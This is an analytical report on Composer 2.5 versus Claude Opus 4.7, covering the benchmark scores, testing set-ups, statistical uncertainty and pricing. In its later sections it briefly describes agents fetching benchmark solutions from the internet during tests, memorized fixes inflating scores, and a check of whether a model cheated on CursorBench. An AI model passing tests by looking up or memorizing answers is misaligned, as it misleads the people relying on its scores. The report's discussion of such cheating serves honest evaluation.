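# Composer 2.5 and Claude Opus 4.7: coding benchmark scores and prices compared

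## The two models, the tests and the prices being compared

Composer 2.5 is an AI model for writing software from Cursor, a company best known for its code editor. When it came out on 18 May 2026, Cursor reported that it did about as well on coding tests as Claude Opus 4.7, then the best model that the AI company Anthropic offered to the general public, at a tenth of the price. On one of those tests, SWE-Bench Multilingual, Composer 2.5 scored 79.8% and Opus 4.7 scored 80.5%. The price comparison is per token, the unit of text (often part of a word) that language models read and write and that companies charge for. *Introducing Composer 2.5*, Cursor's launch announcement, lists a price of $0.50 per million input tokens and $2.50 per million output tokens. Anthropic charged $5 and $25 for Opus 4.7.

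If that comparison holds up in ordinary work, a software team could save most of its bill by switching models. But Cursor's announcement lists two speeds, and only the slower one, Standard, is a tenth of Opus 4.7's price. The quicker one, Fast, is the default and costs $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, three-fifths of Opus 4.7's rate. The cost of a job also depends on how many tokens the model uses. At the same rate, a model that needs twice as many tokens to fix the same bug costs twice as much.

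### Who makes and sells the models

Cursor began with an editor for programmers and sold access to other companies' models inside it long before it had a model of its own, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, an article in the newsletter The Batch. It still does both, so Anthropic and OpenAI are its suppliers as well as its rivals. Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, contributed praise to both companies' launch announcements that spring, calling Opus 4.7 "a very impressive coding model" in Anthropic's.

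Composer 2.5 followed Composer 2, which Cursor released in March. Cursor built both by taking Kimi K2.5, a publicly downloadable model from the Chinese company Moonshot, and training it further on programming work. The Batch's article gives the size as 1.04 trillion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), of which 32 billion are used for any one token. The model can take in up to 200,000 tokens at once.

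Composer 2.5 is available through Cursor's own products rather than general cloud providers. Cursor's product page, *Composer*, states that the model is "only available in Cursor", meaning the company's desktop app, website, command-line program and mobile app, plus a kit for developers building their own agents on it. However, Hisokawa (2026) reported in *Composer 2.5 Launches in Grok Build, Targets Coding Market* that the model also became available on 1 June in Grok Build, a coding tool from Elon Musk's company SpaceX.

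Claude Opus 4.7 is a general model that is also good at code. Anthropic's *Release notes* date its launch to 16 April 2026, about a month before Composer 2.5. Customers can use it in Anthropic's apps, through its programming interface (API), on the Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds, or in Cursor. Anthropic had a stronger model at the time, Claude Mythos Preview, but limited its release because of what it could do in cybersecurity.

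The third model in Cursor's comparison is GPT-5.5. OpenAI released it in ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex on 23 April 2026, and in its API a day later. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) lists it at $5 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens, slightly above Opus 4.7's list price.

SpaceX has since bought Cursor. In April 2026 it obtained the right either to buy Cursor for $60 billion or to pay $10 billion for the two companies' joint work. By the time Composer 2.5 came out, Cursor was already training a much larger model with SpaceX's AI division. *SpaceX completes all-stock Cursor acquisition at $60 billion implied value* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports that the purchase took effect on 14 August and made Anysphere, the company behind Cursor, a wholly owned subsidiary. *SpaceX has closed its $60bn Cursor deal* (The Next Web) adds that SpaceX confirmed the completion in a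 regulatory filing.

Two weeks after SpaceX's acquisition of Cursor closed, OpenAI announced in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) that it would stop providing its models to Cursor, and proposed 12 November as the date. It said it could not be confident that SpaceX would keep to OpenAI's terms of service. That date has passed, and the models are still available in Cursor. According to AlternativeTo's *SpaceX rebrands Cursor as Grok Build* (2026), the cutoff now has no announced date.

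*Cursor Has Been Officially Grok-Ified* (Bonifacic, 2026) reported that Cursor's editor was renamed "Grok Build" on 30 November. It shares the name with SpaceX's terminal tool, which had it first, and both run on the software that Cursor wrote to drive its agents.

### How an agent fixes a bug, and what the customer pays for

Suppose an online shop has a bug, and a programmer enters the prompt "discount codes apply twice at checkout, please fix."

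On its own, the language model can only produce text, and it has no direct access to the shop's code. A program around it, the *harness*, sends it the request, standing instructions and a list of tools. Cursor's documentation page *Composer 2.5* lists that model's tools, which can find files and search inside them, read and edit files, run commands, search the web, operate a browser, and ask the user a question. The model first outputs a request to search for the word "discount", and the harness runs the search and returns the results. Through the harness, the model then opens two files, finds that the cart and the payment page both subtract the discount, deletes one of the subtractions, and runs the shop's automated tests. One test fails because the printed receipt relied on the deleted line. The model repairs the receipt, runs the tests again, and stops when they pass.

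A language model working in a loop like this is a *coding agent*. Cursor's command-line harness is Cursor CLI, Anthropic's is Claude Code and OpenAI's is Codex. The harness affects test scores, because clumsier tools or worse instructions can make the same model fail a task it would otherwise finish. Cursor offers Composer 2.5 only in its own products, so outside testers nearly always measure the model and Cursor's harness together.

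Everything the harness sends is billed as input, and everything the model writes, including its reasoning, is billed as output. The model has no memory between steps, so the harness sends the whole history again at each step. If the instructions, tool list and bug report come to 10,000 tokens and the fix takes ten steps, the harness sends those tokens ten times. That makes 100,000 input tokens, which would cost 50 cents at Opus 4.7's full input rate.

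In practice they cost much less, because the provider can store text that the model has already processed and charge a lower rate for it as *cached input* when it is sent again. Anthropic's *Pricing* lists that rate as $0.50 per million tokens for Opus 4.7, a tenth of the normal rate. Storing the text the first time adds a surcharge of 25% to the normal rate. With caching, the 50 cents becomes about 11 cents. Cursor's discount is smaller, and its *Models & Pricing* lists a cached rate of $0.20 per million tokens for Composer 2.5 Standard. Opus 4.7 therefore costs two and a half times as much as Composer 2.5 on cached input, compared with ten times as much on uncached input.

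The amount of text in a token also varies, because each developer splits text differently. Anthropic changed its method with Opus 4.7 and warned that the same text could now produce up to 1.35 times as many tokens as before. The list price did not change, so some customers would pay more to send the same files.

How many steps the agent takes depends partly on its *effort level*, a setting that controls how much the model reasons and works before finishing. On low effort, an agent might just delete the extra subtraction. On high effort, it might also look for other places where the discount goes wrong and write a test to catch the bug if it returns. Higher effort tends to give better results but uses more tokens. Opus 4.7 introduced a level called xhigh, between high and max, and Anthropic made it the default in Claude Code.

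A coding benchmark is a test made up of many tasks like the discount bug, each with a check that decides whether the agent succeeded. The *pass rate* is the share of tasks solved, averaged over attempts. An agent's results can vary between attempts, so careful testers repeat each task. Anthropic ran each task in one benchmark, Terminal-Bench 2.0, five times. An agent that solved the discount bug in three of five runs would score 60% on that task, and the reported score is the average over all tasks.

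### Cursor's launch table

Cursor compared four models on three tests. In Terminal-Bench 2.0, an agent does jobs by typing commands into a terminal. In SWE-Bench Multilingual, it fixes issues in real open-source projects in several programming languages. CursorBench is Cursor's private test.

| Test | Composer 2.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | Composer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 69.3% | 69.4% | 82.7% | 61.7% |
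| SWE-Bench Multilingual | 79.8% | 80.5% | 77.8% | 73.7% |
| CursorBench 3.1 | 63.2% | 64.8% (max); 61.6% (xhigh, default) | 64.3% (xhigh); 59.2% (medium, default) | 52.2% |

Composer 2.5 nearly ties with Opus 4.7. It is 0.1 percentage points behind on Terminal-Bench and 0.7 behind on SWE-Bench Multilingual. On CursorBench, Opus 4.7 leads by 1.6 points at max effort and trails by 1.6 at its default effort level. Cursor reports a single CursorBench score for Composer 2.5, without an effort level.

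GPT-5.5 beats Composer 2.5 by 13.4 points on Terminal-Bench, a bigger gap than any between Composer 2.5 and its predecessor, but trails it by 2 points on SWE-Bench Multilingual. Cursor's product page describes Composer 2.5 as offering "frontier-level coding" across all three tests. That description is hard to reconcile with the Terminal-Bench scores printed just above it, unless "frontier" means only Opus 4.7.

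Cursor notes under the table that "Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 use self-reported scores for public evals," meaning scores that each model's maker measured and published itself, in a setup it chose. So in the first two rows, Cursor measured its own models and copied the rivals' numbers. Because the 69.3 and the 69.4 come from different companies, the difference of a tenth of a point is almost no evidence of which model is better. OpenAI's announcement contains both rivals' Terminal-Bench figures but no SWE-Bench Multilingual score for GPT-5.5, so the 77.8 must come from somewhere else.

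In the CursorBench row, by contrast, one company tested all four models. This makes the comparison more even, but the company also wrote the test and sells two of the models.

### The position in December 2026

Cursor now belongs to SpaceX and is called Grok Build, and both models are still on sale at their May prices. Cursor's price list also includes three Grok models that it trained jointly with SpaceX's AI division. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* lists Opus 4.7 as active, with retirement no earlier than 16 April 2027, and Cursor still offers it but hides it from the model menu by default. Opus 4.7 is no longer near the top of Anthropic's range. Its successor, Opus 4.8, came out on 28 May, ten days after Composer 2.5, and Anthropic has released several stronger models since, most recently Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November (Releasebot, *Claude Developer Platform Updates & Release Notes*).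 The current Opus model is also cheaper than the one Cursor chose for its comparison. Anthropic's *Claude Opus 5.5* lists it at $4 for input and $20 for output, which makes Composer 2.5 Standard an eighth of its price. The new model can't simply be added to the launch table, because the tests have also changed. In September, *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5, beating Fable 5.1 on key agentic benchmarks* (Franzen, 2026) reported results from Terminal-Bench 4.0 and CursorBench 4.0, which are not directly comparable with scores on versions 2.0 and 3.1.

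## Company-reported scores on SWE-Bench Multilingual and Terminal-Bench 2.0

Composer 2.5 nearly ties Opus 4.7 on two public tests, SWE-Bench Multilingual and Terminal-Bench 2.0. Both give an agent a computer with some files and a written request, then use a script to check the result. Whether a gap of 0.7 or 0.1 points is meaningful depends on how many tasks each test has and whether Cursor and Anthropic ran the tests the same way, which they almost certainly didn't for Terminal-Bench.

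### SWE-Bench Multilingual: 300 bug fixes

SWE-Bench Multilingual first appeared in *SWE-smith* (2025), a paper mostly about creating bugs to train coding agents on. The older SWE-Bench draws on projects written mainly in Python, and the researchers thought developers had fitted their agents too closely to Python's tools. So they collected 300 tasks from 42 open-source projects in nine other languages. SWE-bench's *Multilingual leaderboard* lists 42 to 44 tasks each for Go, Java, PHP, Ruby, Rust, C/C++ and JavaScript/TypeScript. Twelve of the tasks come from the database Redis and two from the file-search tool ripgrep.

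Each task comes from a real repair to a project on GitHub, where most open-source projects keep their code. Users there report problems as "issues" and developers propose changes as "pull requests". The benchmark's makers look for pull requests that refer to an issue and add at least one new test. They then rebuild the project as it stood before the change and check that the new test fails on the old code and passes on the repaired code. Few pull requests qualify. Of 2,434 from Flask, a Python web framework in the original SWE-Bench, 107 referred to an issue and added a test, and 11 became usable tasks after about 38 hours of work. For the multilingual version, one researcher collected the tasks and a team of three removed those whose issue text was too vague.

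If the online shop with the discount bug were an open-source project, the agent would receive the shop's code from just before the repair and the report that discount codes apply twice, but not the developer's repair or the test that came with it. The agent could search and edit the code and run whatever it liked. Once it stopped, the scoring program would add the hidden test, which might put a $100 basket through checkout with a 10% code and check that the total is $90. The program would also rerun tests that passed before, in case the agent had broken something else. The task would count as solved only if every test passed, with no partial credit for a nearly correct repair.

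Nobody reads the code, so a messy repair scores as much as a neat one. The median number of tests that must go from failing to passing is one, so in at least half the tasks only one new test checks the repair.

Most of the repairs in SWE-Bench Multilingual are small. They average 48 changed lines, but a few large ones raise the average. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), on the previous model, puts the median at 7 to 10 lines for this test and for SWE-Bench Verified, a related Python test. The report criticizes such tests for concentrating on isolated bugs, describing them in far more detail than a working programmer would, and sometimes failing correct solutions that differ from the expected one. Cursor has its own test to promote, but the criticism seems fair. A high score is evidence that an agent can make small, well-described repairs in an unfamiliar project, but weaker evidence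 that it can build something new from a vague request.

SWE-Bench Multilingual was hard when it came out. In the first result SWE-bench reported, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 43%, compared with 63% on SWE-Bench Verified. About a year later, Opus 4.7 scored nearly twice as high on the multilingual test.

### Terminal-Bench 2.0: 89 jobs at a command line

Terminal-Bench covers more kinds of work. Stanford University and the Laude Institute lead the project, and outside contributors write many of the tasks by hand. Merrill and Shaw (2025) wrote in *Introducing Terminal-Bench 2.0 and Harbor* that they wanted a harder version and that some tasks in the first version were unreliable. For example, a solution to the download-youtube task could work one day and fail the next because YouTube kept changing its defenses against bots.

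Terminal-Bench 2.0 has 89 tasks. They span 16 categories, including software engineering, security, scientific computing and games, according to *Toward Generalist Autonomous Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement* (2026). *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026) describes four parts to each task: a written instruction, a container (a sealed-off virtual computer with the necessary files), a set of tests, and a reference solution that shows the task can be done. The agent works from the instruction inside the container. When it finishes or runs out of time, the tests check the result.

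One of the 89 tasks, bn-fit-modify, requires the agent to fit a Bayesian network, a statistical model of how the variables in a dataset depend on one another. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports that some models begin by installing the usual Python data science packages. If the container has too little memory, it runs out during the installation and shuts down before the agent has written any of its solution. Other models write the mathematics from scratch using only Python's standard library, and they don't hit the limit. Whether a model passes this task can therefore depend on how much memory the tester provides.

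Other tasks were faulty. On 6 May 2026, twelve days before Composer 2.5 came out, the Terminal-Bench team (2026) released version 2.1, which repaired 28 of the 89 tasks. Nine relied on something on the internet that had changed. Eight had too little memory, computing power or time for at least one valid approach to finish reliably. Others had instructions that didn't match their tests. The instructions for query-optimize specified a PostgreSQL database query, but the tests checked for output from a different system, Spark SQL, so an agent that followed the instructions could fail.

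Anthropic and OpenAI reported Terminal-Bench 2.0 scores when they launched their models in April, and Cursor needed to use the same version to list their scores beside its own. Nearly a third of the tasks behind the 69.3% and 69.4% scores therefore had a fault that the benchmark's makers had already found and fixed.

### How much of a gap chance can produce

A test is only a sample of possible tasks, and each model would have scored a little differently on another set of 300 bugs. The standard error measures how far a score typically falls from the score the agent would get on an unlimited number of similar tasks. For a pass rate p on n tasks, it is √(p(1 − p)/n).

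For Opus 4.7 on SWE-Bench Multilingual, p is 0.805 and n is 300, which gives a standard error of 2.3 percentage points. Composer 2.5's is the same size. The difference between the two scores has a larger standard error because either score can be off. It is the square root of the sum of the two squared errors, or 3.3 points. The gap between the models is 0.7 points, which is about two tasks out of 300 and roughly a fifth of its standard error. A range of two standard errors either way, which covers about 95% of cases, runs from Opus 4.7 being 7 points better to Composer 2.5 being 6 points better.

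Terminal-Bench has a much smaller sample of 89 tasks, so each score has an error of 4.9 points and the difference between them has an error of 6.9. The 0.1-point gap is less than a tenth of one task, and the true difference could be as much as 14 points in either direction. Two equally skilled agents, each tested on its own set of 89 tasks, would typically score five or six points apart, so the closeness of these scores is partly luck.

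GPT-5.5 leads Composer 2.5 by 13.4 points, or about 12 tasks, with a standard error of 6.3 points. Two equally good agents would produce a gap at least that large about once in 30 tries.

These calculations overstate the error because they treat each score as a single run on its own set of tasks. The companies repeat their runs, and all the models are tested on the same tasks.

Averaging repeated runs reduces the effect of chance on a score. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus collected 60,000 attempts on SWE-Bench Verified from three models in two harnesses. The same model's score varied by 2.2 to 6 points depending on which run they picked. The standard deviation between runs was above 1.5 points even when they set the models' output to be as predictable as possible. SWE-Bench Verified has 500 tasks, so the same instability on a 300-task test would give a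 standard deviation of about 2 points.

Anthropic made five attempts per task on Terminal-Bench, while Cursor doesn't say how many times it ran the benchmark. Cursor's 69.3% can't come from a single run, because solving 61 of the 89 tasks gives 68.5% and solving 62 gives 69.7%. If Cursor counted every task, it would have needed at least three full runs to get that score. Its 79.8% on the 300 tasks in SWE-Bench Multilingual also can't come from a single run, since it falls between 239 and 240 solved, but two runs would be enough.

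How much repeated runs reduce the error depends on the tasks. If the agent always solved some Terminal-Bench tasks and never solved the rest, all five runs would give the same score and the error would stay at 4.9 points. If it instead had a 69% chance of solving each task on every run, five runs would cut the error to 2.2 points. Real tasks are a mixture, so the error on a five-run score lies somewhere between the two. More runs don't reduce the error that comes from which 89 tasks are in the benchmark.

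If both agents find the same bugs easy and the same bugs hard, testing them on the same tasks also reduces the error on the difference between their scores, because tasks that both solve or both fail cancel out. Suppose Opus 4.7 and Composer 2.5 each tried the 300 bugs once, and Opus 4.7 alone solved 16 while Composer 2.5 alone solved 14. The error on the difference would be the square root of those 30 disagreements, divided by 300, which is 1.8 points instead of 3.3. That is still well above the 0.7-point gap.

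A gap of two tasks in one run isn't good evidence, however closely the models' results agree. With the most agreement possible, the models would disagree on only two tasks and Opus 4.7 would win both. If each model were equally likely to win each of those tasks, one of them would win both half the time.

The same correction makes GPT-5.5's lead look more reliable. If GPT-5.5 alone solved 16 of the 89 terminal tasks and Composer 2.5 alone solved 4, the standard error would fall to about 5 points and the lead would be nearly three standard errors. An exact calculation requires task-by-task results, but the three companies' launch posts give only totals.

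### The set-ups behind the Terminal-Bench scores

This comparison assumes that the companies ran the same test under the same conditions. Anthropic discloses the most about its conditions. It ran Opus 4.7 in Terminus-2, the test's own plain harness, in which a model can only type into a terminal and read the screen. It turned off thinking, the reasoning a model writes out before it acts. It guaranteed each container the memory and computing power that the test's makers recommend, and let each use up to three times as much.

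OpenAI reports that it ran GPT-5.5 at xhigh effort in "a research environment", which can give slightly different output from the version in ChatGPT. Cursor's launch post doesn't describe the set-up for Composer 2.5's public scores. In its report on Composer 2, Cursor says it ran its own models in its own harness and added instructions to each Terminal-Bench request about where to put files or how to set up the environment. The May table repeats Composer 2's score of 61.7%, so Cursor probably tested Composer 2.5 in the same way.

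| | Composer 2.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 score | 69.3% | 69.4% | 82.7% |
| Harness | Probably Cursor's own, as for Composer 2 | Terminus-2 | Not stated |
| Reasoning | Not stated | Thinking switched off | xhigh effort |
| Attempts per task | Not stated | Five | Not stated |
| Memory and computing power | Not stated | Up to three times the recommended amount | Not stated |

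The closest scores in Cursor's table therefore compare Composer 2.5, most likely run in its own harness, with Opus 4.7 run in the plainest harness available and with thinking turned off. This seems to put Opus 4.7 at a serious disadvantage, but its size depends on how much the harness affects scores, and published figures on that vary widely.

The best collection is on Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1*, a copy of the test's leaderboard kept by a data company that helped write the tasks. On version 2.0, GPT-5.4, the predecessor of GPT-5.5, scored 76% in OpenAI's Codex and 55.1% in Terminus-2. That 21-point difference is larger than the gap between any two models in Cursor's Terminal-Bench row, except GPT-5.5 and Composer 2, which are also 21 points apart. Opus 4.6, by contrast, scored lower in Claude Code (58%) than in Terminus-2 (62.9%). After the test's makers repaired the 28 tasks, Opus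 4.6 rose to 70.1% in Claude Code but only to 63.8% in Terminus-2, so the faults in those tasks had lowered its score far more in Claude Code.

The leaderboard lists Opus 4.7 only on the repaired version, where it scored 68.9% in Claude Code and 66.1% in Terminus-2. If the gap is similar on the original version, Anthropic's choice of harness lowered Opus 4.7's score by about 3 points, but the Opus 4.6 results are a reason not to rely on that estimate. The leaderboard gives these scores margins of just under 3 points, which seem to account for variation between repeated runs but not for the choice of tasks.

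GPT-5.5 still leads Opus 4.7 when both use the same harness. In Terminus-2 on the repaired tasks, GPT-5.5 scored 78% and Opus 4.7 scored 66.1%. However, *Toward Generalist Autonomous Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement* reports a GPT-5.5 score below that Opus 4.7 result. In its baseline run with an unmodified Terminus-2, GPT-5.5 solved 21 of 36 tasks from version 2.0, or 58.3%. The full leaderboard deserves more weight, because a sample of 36 has a standard error of about 8 points and this one included tasks that the makers had not yet repaired. Still, 58.3% is about 24 points below the 82.7% that OpenAI published.

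GPT-5.5's lead over Composer 2.5 may also be smaller for people who use it inside Cursor. For the Composer 2 report, Cursor ran several OpenAI models in its own harness. GPT-5.4 scored 66.5%, compared with the 75.1% OpenAI reported, and GPT-5.3-Codex scored 64.8%, compared with 77.3%. Part of the drop came from OpenAI's safety filters, which blocked five tasks for GPT-5.4 and three for GPT-5.3-Codex. Cursor counted each blocked task as a failure, and five tasks are worth 5.6 points. If GPT-5.5 lost as much as these two models did, its 13.4-point lead over Composer 2.5 would shrink to between 1 and 5 points. But it might lose much less. GPT-5.2 dropped only 1.7 points in Cursor's harness, and Z.ai's GLM-5 gained 3.4.

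### What a bigger computer does to a score

Anthropic discovered by accident that computing resources affect benchmark scores. Its Terminal-Bench scores didn't match the official leaderboard, and up to 6% of tasks were failing because of container problems, most of them unrelated to the model's ability. This happened because Anthropic's system shut down a container as soon as it exceeded the recommended memory, while the official leaderboard's system allowed short bursts above that amount.

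Anthropic kept the model, harness and tasks the same and changed only the resource limits, in six steps from strict enforcement to no limit. Container failures fell from 5.8% of tasks under the strict limit to 2.1% at three times the recommended amount and 0.5% with no limit. Up to three times the recommended amount, changes in the pass rate were within the noise, because most agents whose containers crashed would have failed anyway. Beyond that point, the pass rate rose by almost 4 points, more than the drop in container failures, because agents could now use approaches that required installing large packages or running programs that need a lot of memory. The total rise in the pass rate between the strict limit and no limit was 6 points.

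Anthropic ran this experiment mostly on its own models. The effect had the same direction in several Claude models but varied in size, and other companies' models were not tested rigorously. But the experiment is clean, and its result goes against Anthropic's interest because it casts doubt on scores the company advertises. The Terminal-Bench team used the method when setting the limits for version 4.0, in which every task also has eight hours to finish.

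Opus 4.7's score comes from the three-times setting, where, according to this study, computing limits no longer hold the model back but the extra resources don't yet make the test easier. If Cursor ran Composer 2.5 with no limits, that alone could have added up to about 4 points. If Cursor strictly enforced the recommended amounts, Composer 2.5 may have lost a little. Either effect could be many times larger than the 0.1-point gap between Composer 2.5 and Opus 4.7. Computing resources alone can't explain GPT-5.5's 13-point lead.

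Anthropic repeated the experiment on SWE-Bench, with 227 problems and ten attempts at each. Five times the memory raised the pass rate by only 1.54 points, since fixing a small bug rarely takes much memory. That is still twice the gap between Opus 4.7 and Composer 2.5 on the multilingual version. Anthropic advises skepticism about any lead below 3 points unless the testers have published and matched their set-ups. By that standard, both of Composer 2.5's deficits warrant skepticism, as does its 2-point lead over GPT-5.5 on SWE-Bench Multilingual.

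Anthropic has since begun to report some of this uncertainty, giving a standard error of 2.6 points for Opus 5.5's score on Terminal-Bench 4.0.

### Who measured what on SWE-Bench Multilingual

Even Anthropic's announcement of Opus 4.7 gives no harness, effort level or number of attempts for the 80.5% on SWE-Bench Multilingual. Cursor's report on Composer 2 describes a prompt that consists of "please solve this github issue" followed by the text of the issue, with no advice about writing or running tests. *SWE-smith* instead instructs its agent to find the relevant code, write a script that reproduces the error, make the repair, run the script again and think about unusual cases. An agent that needs reminding to check its work will do better with the *SWE-smith* instructions.

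The Composer 2 report also gives two scores for each of four models, one measured by Cursor and one published by the model's maker, so readers can estimate how much the difference in set-ups affects scores.

| Model | Cursor's measurement | Maker's own figure | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 75.8% | 77.8% | 2.0 |
| Opus 4.5 | 73.8% | 76.2% | 2.4 |
| GLM-5 | 66.9% | 73.3% | 6.4 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 65.1% | 73.0% | 7.9 |

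The maker's figure is higher every time. Companies may work harder to get good scores from their own models, or Cursor's harness may suit other companies' models badly. Both are probably true to some extent. Composer 2.5's 79.8% presumably comes from Cursor's harness and Opus 4.7's 80.5% from Anthropic's. If Opus 4.7 lost the same 2 to 2.4 points in Cursor's harness as the two models before it, it would score a little over 78%, about 1.5 points behind Composer 2.5.

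Cursor published both numbers in March but only the makers' figures in May. On this test, that choice probably made Composer 2.5 look slightly worse against Opus 4.7, so it would be unfair to accuse Cursor of picking the flattering number.

OpenAI's announcement doesn't include the 77.8% score for GPT-5.5. The Composer 2 report has no OpenAI figure for GPT-5.4 either, only Cursor's own measurement of 76.8%. Most likely, Cursor also measured GPT-5.5 itself, and its note about self-reported scores is slightly wrong. Anthropic had reported exactly 77.8% for Opus 4.6 too, which may be a coincidence.

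These problems least affect the comparison between Composer 2.5 and Composer 2, since Cursor ran both. The new model gained 6.1 points on SWE-Bench Multilingual and 7.6 on Terminal-Bench. Neither gain reaches two standard errors on the simple calculation above, but Cursor almost certainly did improve its model, because scores rose on two unrelated tests and the true error is smaller when both models attempt the same tasks.

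### Answers that the models may have seen

Both tests and their solutions are public. This was unavoidable for SWE-Bench Multilingual, because every task is a bug that someone has already fixed on GitHub. Language models are trained on large amounts of public text and code, which may well include these fixes. A model that reproduces a fix from memory passes the task just as it would if it had worked out the fix itself.

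According to Cursor's report on Composer 2, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-Bench Verified, a test in the same family, after it found evidence that leading models could reproduce the developers' repairs from memory. Cursor adds that scores on that test were implausibly close. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and cheap Anthropic model, scored 73.3%, while OpenAI's much larger GPT-5 scored 74.9%, though their scores differ more on broader tests such as Terminal-Bench. If a test partly measures memory, close scores can hide a real difference in skill, which weakens claims based on them.

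Anthropic's screening found signs of memorization in some problems from SWE-Bench Multilingual and two related tests. Anthropic reports in its announcement that Opus 4.7's margin over Opus 4.6 holds when those problems are excluded. That supports the comparison between those two models, which may well have memorized much of the same material, but it doesn't show whether memorization affects the comparison with Composer 2.5. The announcement gives neither the number of flagged problems nor the score without them, and Cursor's launch post mentions no such screening.

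Even a few memorized answers could affect the comparison. If Opus 4.7 had memorized 20 of the 300 repairs and passed all 20, excluding them would lower its score from 80.5% to 79.1%, a drop of twice its lead over Composer 2.5. Composer 2.5 could also have benefited from memorized answers, including any already in Kimi K2.5, the model Cursor started from. The published figures don't show which of the two gained more.

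The Terminal-Bench tasks were new when written, which makes memorization less likely at first. But the tasks, tests and reference solutions are online, and other sites have copied them. An agent with internet access could also look up the answer during the test. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models independently, now scores an attempt as zero if the agent fetched the solution from outside, according to its *Coding Agent Index Methodology*. The company added checks for this kind of cheating in August 2026, three months after Cursor published its table. The Terminal-Bench team dropped two tasks when preparing version 4.0 because their solutions had become public.

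Artificial Analysis replaced Terminal-Bench 2.0 with version 2.1 in August, then moved to version 4.0 in September. Anyone choosing a model today would look at those later results, but the claim that Composer 2.5 matches Opus 4.7 is based on the May scores.

### What "ties with Opus 4.7" can mean on each test

The claim is reasonable for SWE-Bench Multilingual. Both models fix about four in five small, well-described bugs in widely used languages. Given sampling error, Composer 2.5 could be up to 7 points worse, or one extra failure in every 14 tasks. Cursor's own measurements of earlier models make it more likely that Composer 2.5 would score level with Opus 4.7 or slightly ahead if both were tested in the same harness. The claim's weak point is memorization, which could have raised either score by more than the gap between them.

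The Terminal-Bench scores are too imprecise to show that the two models are tied. With 89 tasks, many of them faulty, the true gap could be as wide as 14 points in either direction, and differences in set-up could add several more. Opus 4.7 ran without thinking in a harness that few customers would choose, so any real gap seems more likely to favor Opus 4.7. Based on the 69.3% score, Composer 2.5 is in the same broad range as Opus 4.7 on this kind of work, and probably some way behind GPT-5.5 at its higher effort settings.

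## Scores on CursorBench, Cursor's private test

Cursor ran every model on CursorBench itself, which avoids the mismatched set-ups of the two public tests. The tasks are also closer to what programmers ask for at work, but nobody outside the company can repeat the test.

### Why Cursor wrote its own test

Nate Schmidt, an engineer at Cursor, maintains the company's model evaluations. His team built CursorBench because public benchmark scores no longer matched how developers received new models, according to *Working at the frontier*, Anthropic's customer story about him.

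Cursor explains the mismatch in its report on Composer 2. Besides objecting to small, over-described bugs and memorized answers, Cursor argues that many Terminal-Bench tasks, such as computing chess moves, are puzzles that have little to do with ordinary software work. It adds that public tests mostly check whether the code works, while programmers also care about readable code, speed, cost and how the agent behaves during a session.

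CursorBench tasks come from Cursor's engineers, who use its agent in their daily work. *When You Measure a Model's Coding Ability, What Are You Actually Measuring?* (2026), a critique of the test, describes a tool, Cursor Blame, that traces finished code back to the request that led to it. After some cleaning, the engineer's request becomes the task and the submitted code becomes the reference answer. Cursor replaces or extends the set every two to three months. Much of the code is Cursor's own, but Cursor mentions "large codebases including our own" in its report, so some tasks may come from other codebases.

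CursorBench uses short requests that require large code changes. In version 3, the median request had 390 characters, compared with 1,185 to 3,055 for the public tests in Cursor's comparison. The median reference answer changed 181 lines of code, roughly 20 times as many as on SWE-Bench Multilingual.

### A retry that succeeds and still fails

In one task that Cursor has published, a program makes up to three attempts at a scoring job. An engineer complained that the second and third attempts had succeeded, but the program still ended with an error about failing after three attempts. The engineer pointed the agent to 35 lines of code, asked it to check them for a bug, and told it to look at the logs in Datadog, a monitoring service.

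The fault is in esbuild, not in those lines. Esbuild translates new JavaScript features into older code before the program runs. The engineer's code uses a recent keyword, `using`, which closes a resource automatically at the end of each attempt. Version 0.20.2 of esbuild translated that keyword so that all the attempts shared one record of whether an error had occurred. Nothing cleared the record after the first attempt failed, so the program raised the old error again even when a later attempt succeeded.

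An agent that only reads the 35 lines can easily miss this. The logs don't help much, because they contain misleading warnings from unrelated services. To find the cause, the agent has to notice that the code doesn't behave as written, and then suspect the tool that translates the code. The discount bug in the online shop would be much easier, since the faulty line is in the shop's own code and the report describes what it does wrong.

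Other tasks are difficult in different ways. In one, an engineer had seen chat responses that repeated their opening words in ever longer fragments, and wanted to know how common this was. The agent gets 954 saved responses and has to write a program that counts the faulty ones exactly. Some files contain a less obvious form of the bug that the request doesn't mention. Schmidt describes another task that consists of an error printout and the word "fix", and one that tests whether the agent will contradict a user who blames the wrong part of the program.

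### How Cursor grades the answers

The retry bug has more than one good repair. An agent could update esbuild or rewrite the line without the new keyword. A test script written around one repair might reject the other, which is one of Cursor's complaints about public benchmarks. CursorBench instead uses an AI agent as the grader, so that different correct answers can pass. *When You Measure a Model's Coding Ability, What Are You Actually Measuring?* adds that the evaluation considers whether the new code follows the project's existing structure and practices. Cursor runs the whole set several times in the same harness its customers use and averages the results.

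Grading with a model suits vague requests, but outsiders can't check the grades as they could by rerunning a script. Cursor's results pages don't name the grading model, show its instructions or report how often its grades match a human reviewer's. Cursor has revised the grading at least once. The changelog for version 3.1 mentions better criteria for some of the editing tasks.

When Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 set a record of 72.9% on version 3.1, Schmidt's team at Cursor wondered whether it was cheating. They read transcripts of its work on the hardest tasks and concluded that it had earned the score. Cursor's launch post for Composer 2.5 doesn't mention a similar check of that model's transcripts.

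Apart from a few examples, Cursor keeps the tasks private, along with the code they run on and the number of tasks. A model can't memorize answers that never appeared online, but the privacy also means that every published CursorBench score comes from Cursor. The research group Epoch AI lists the benchmark but copies the scores from Cursor's leaderboard, so its listing doesn't independently confirm them.

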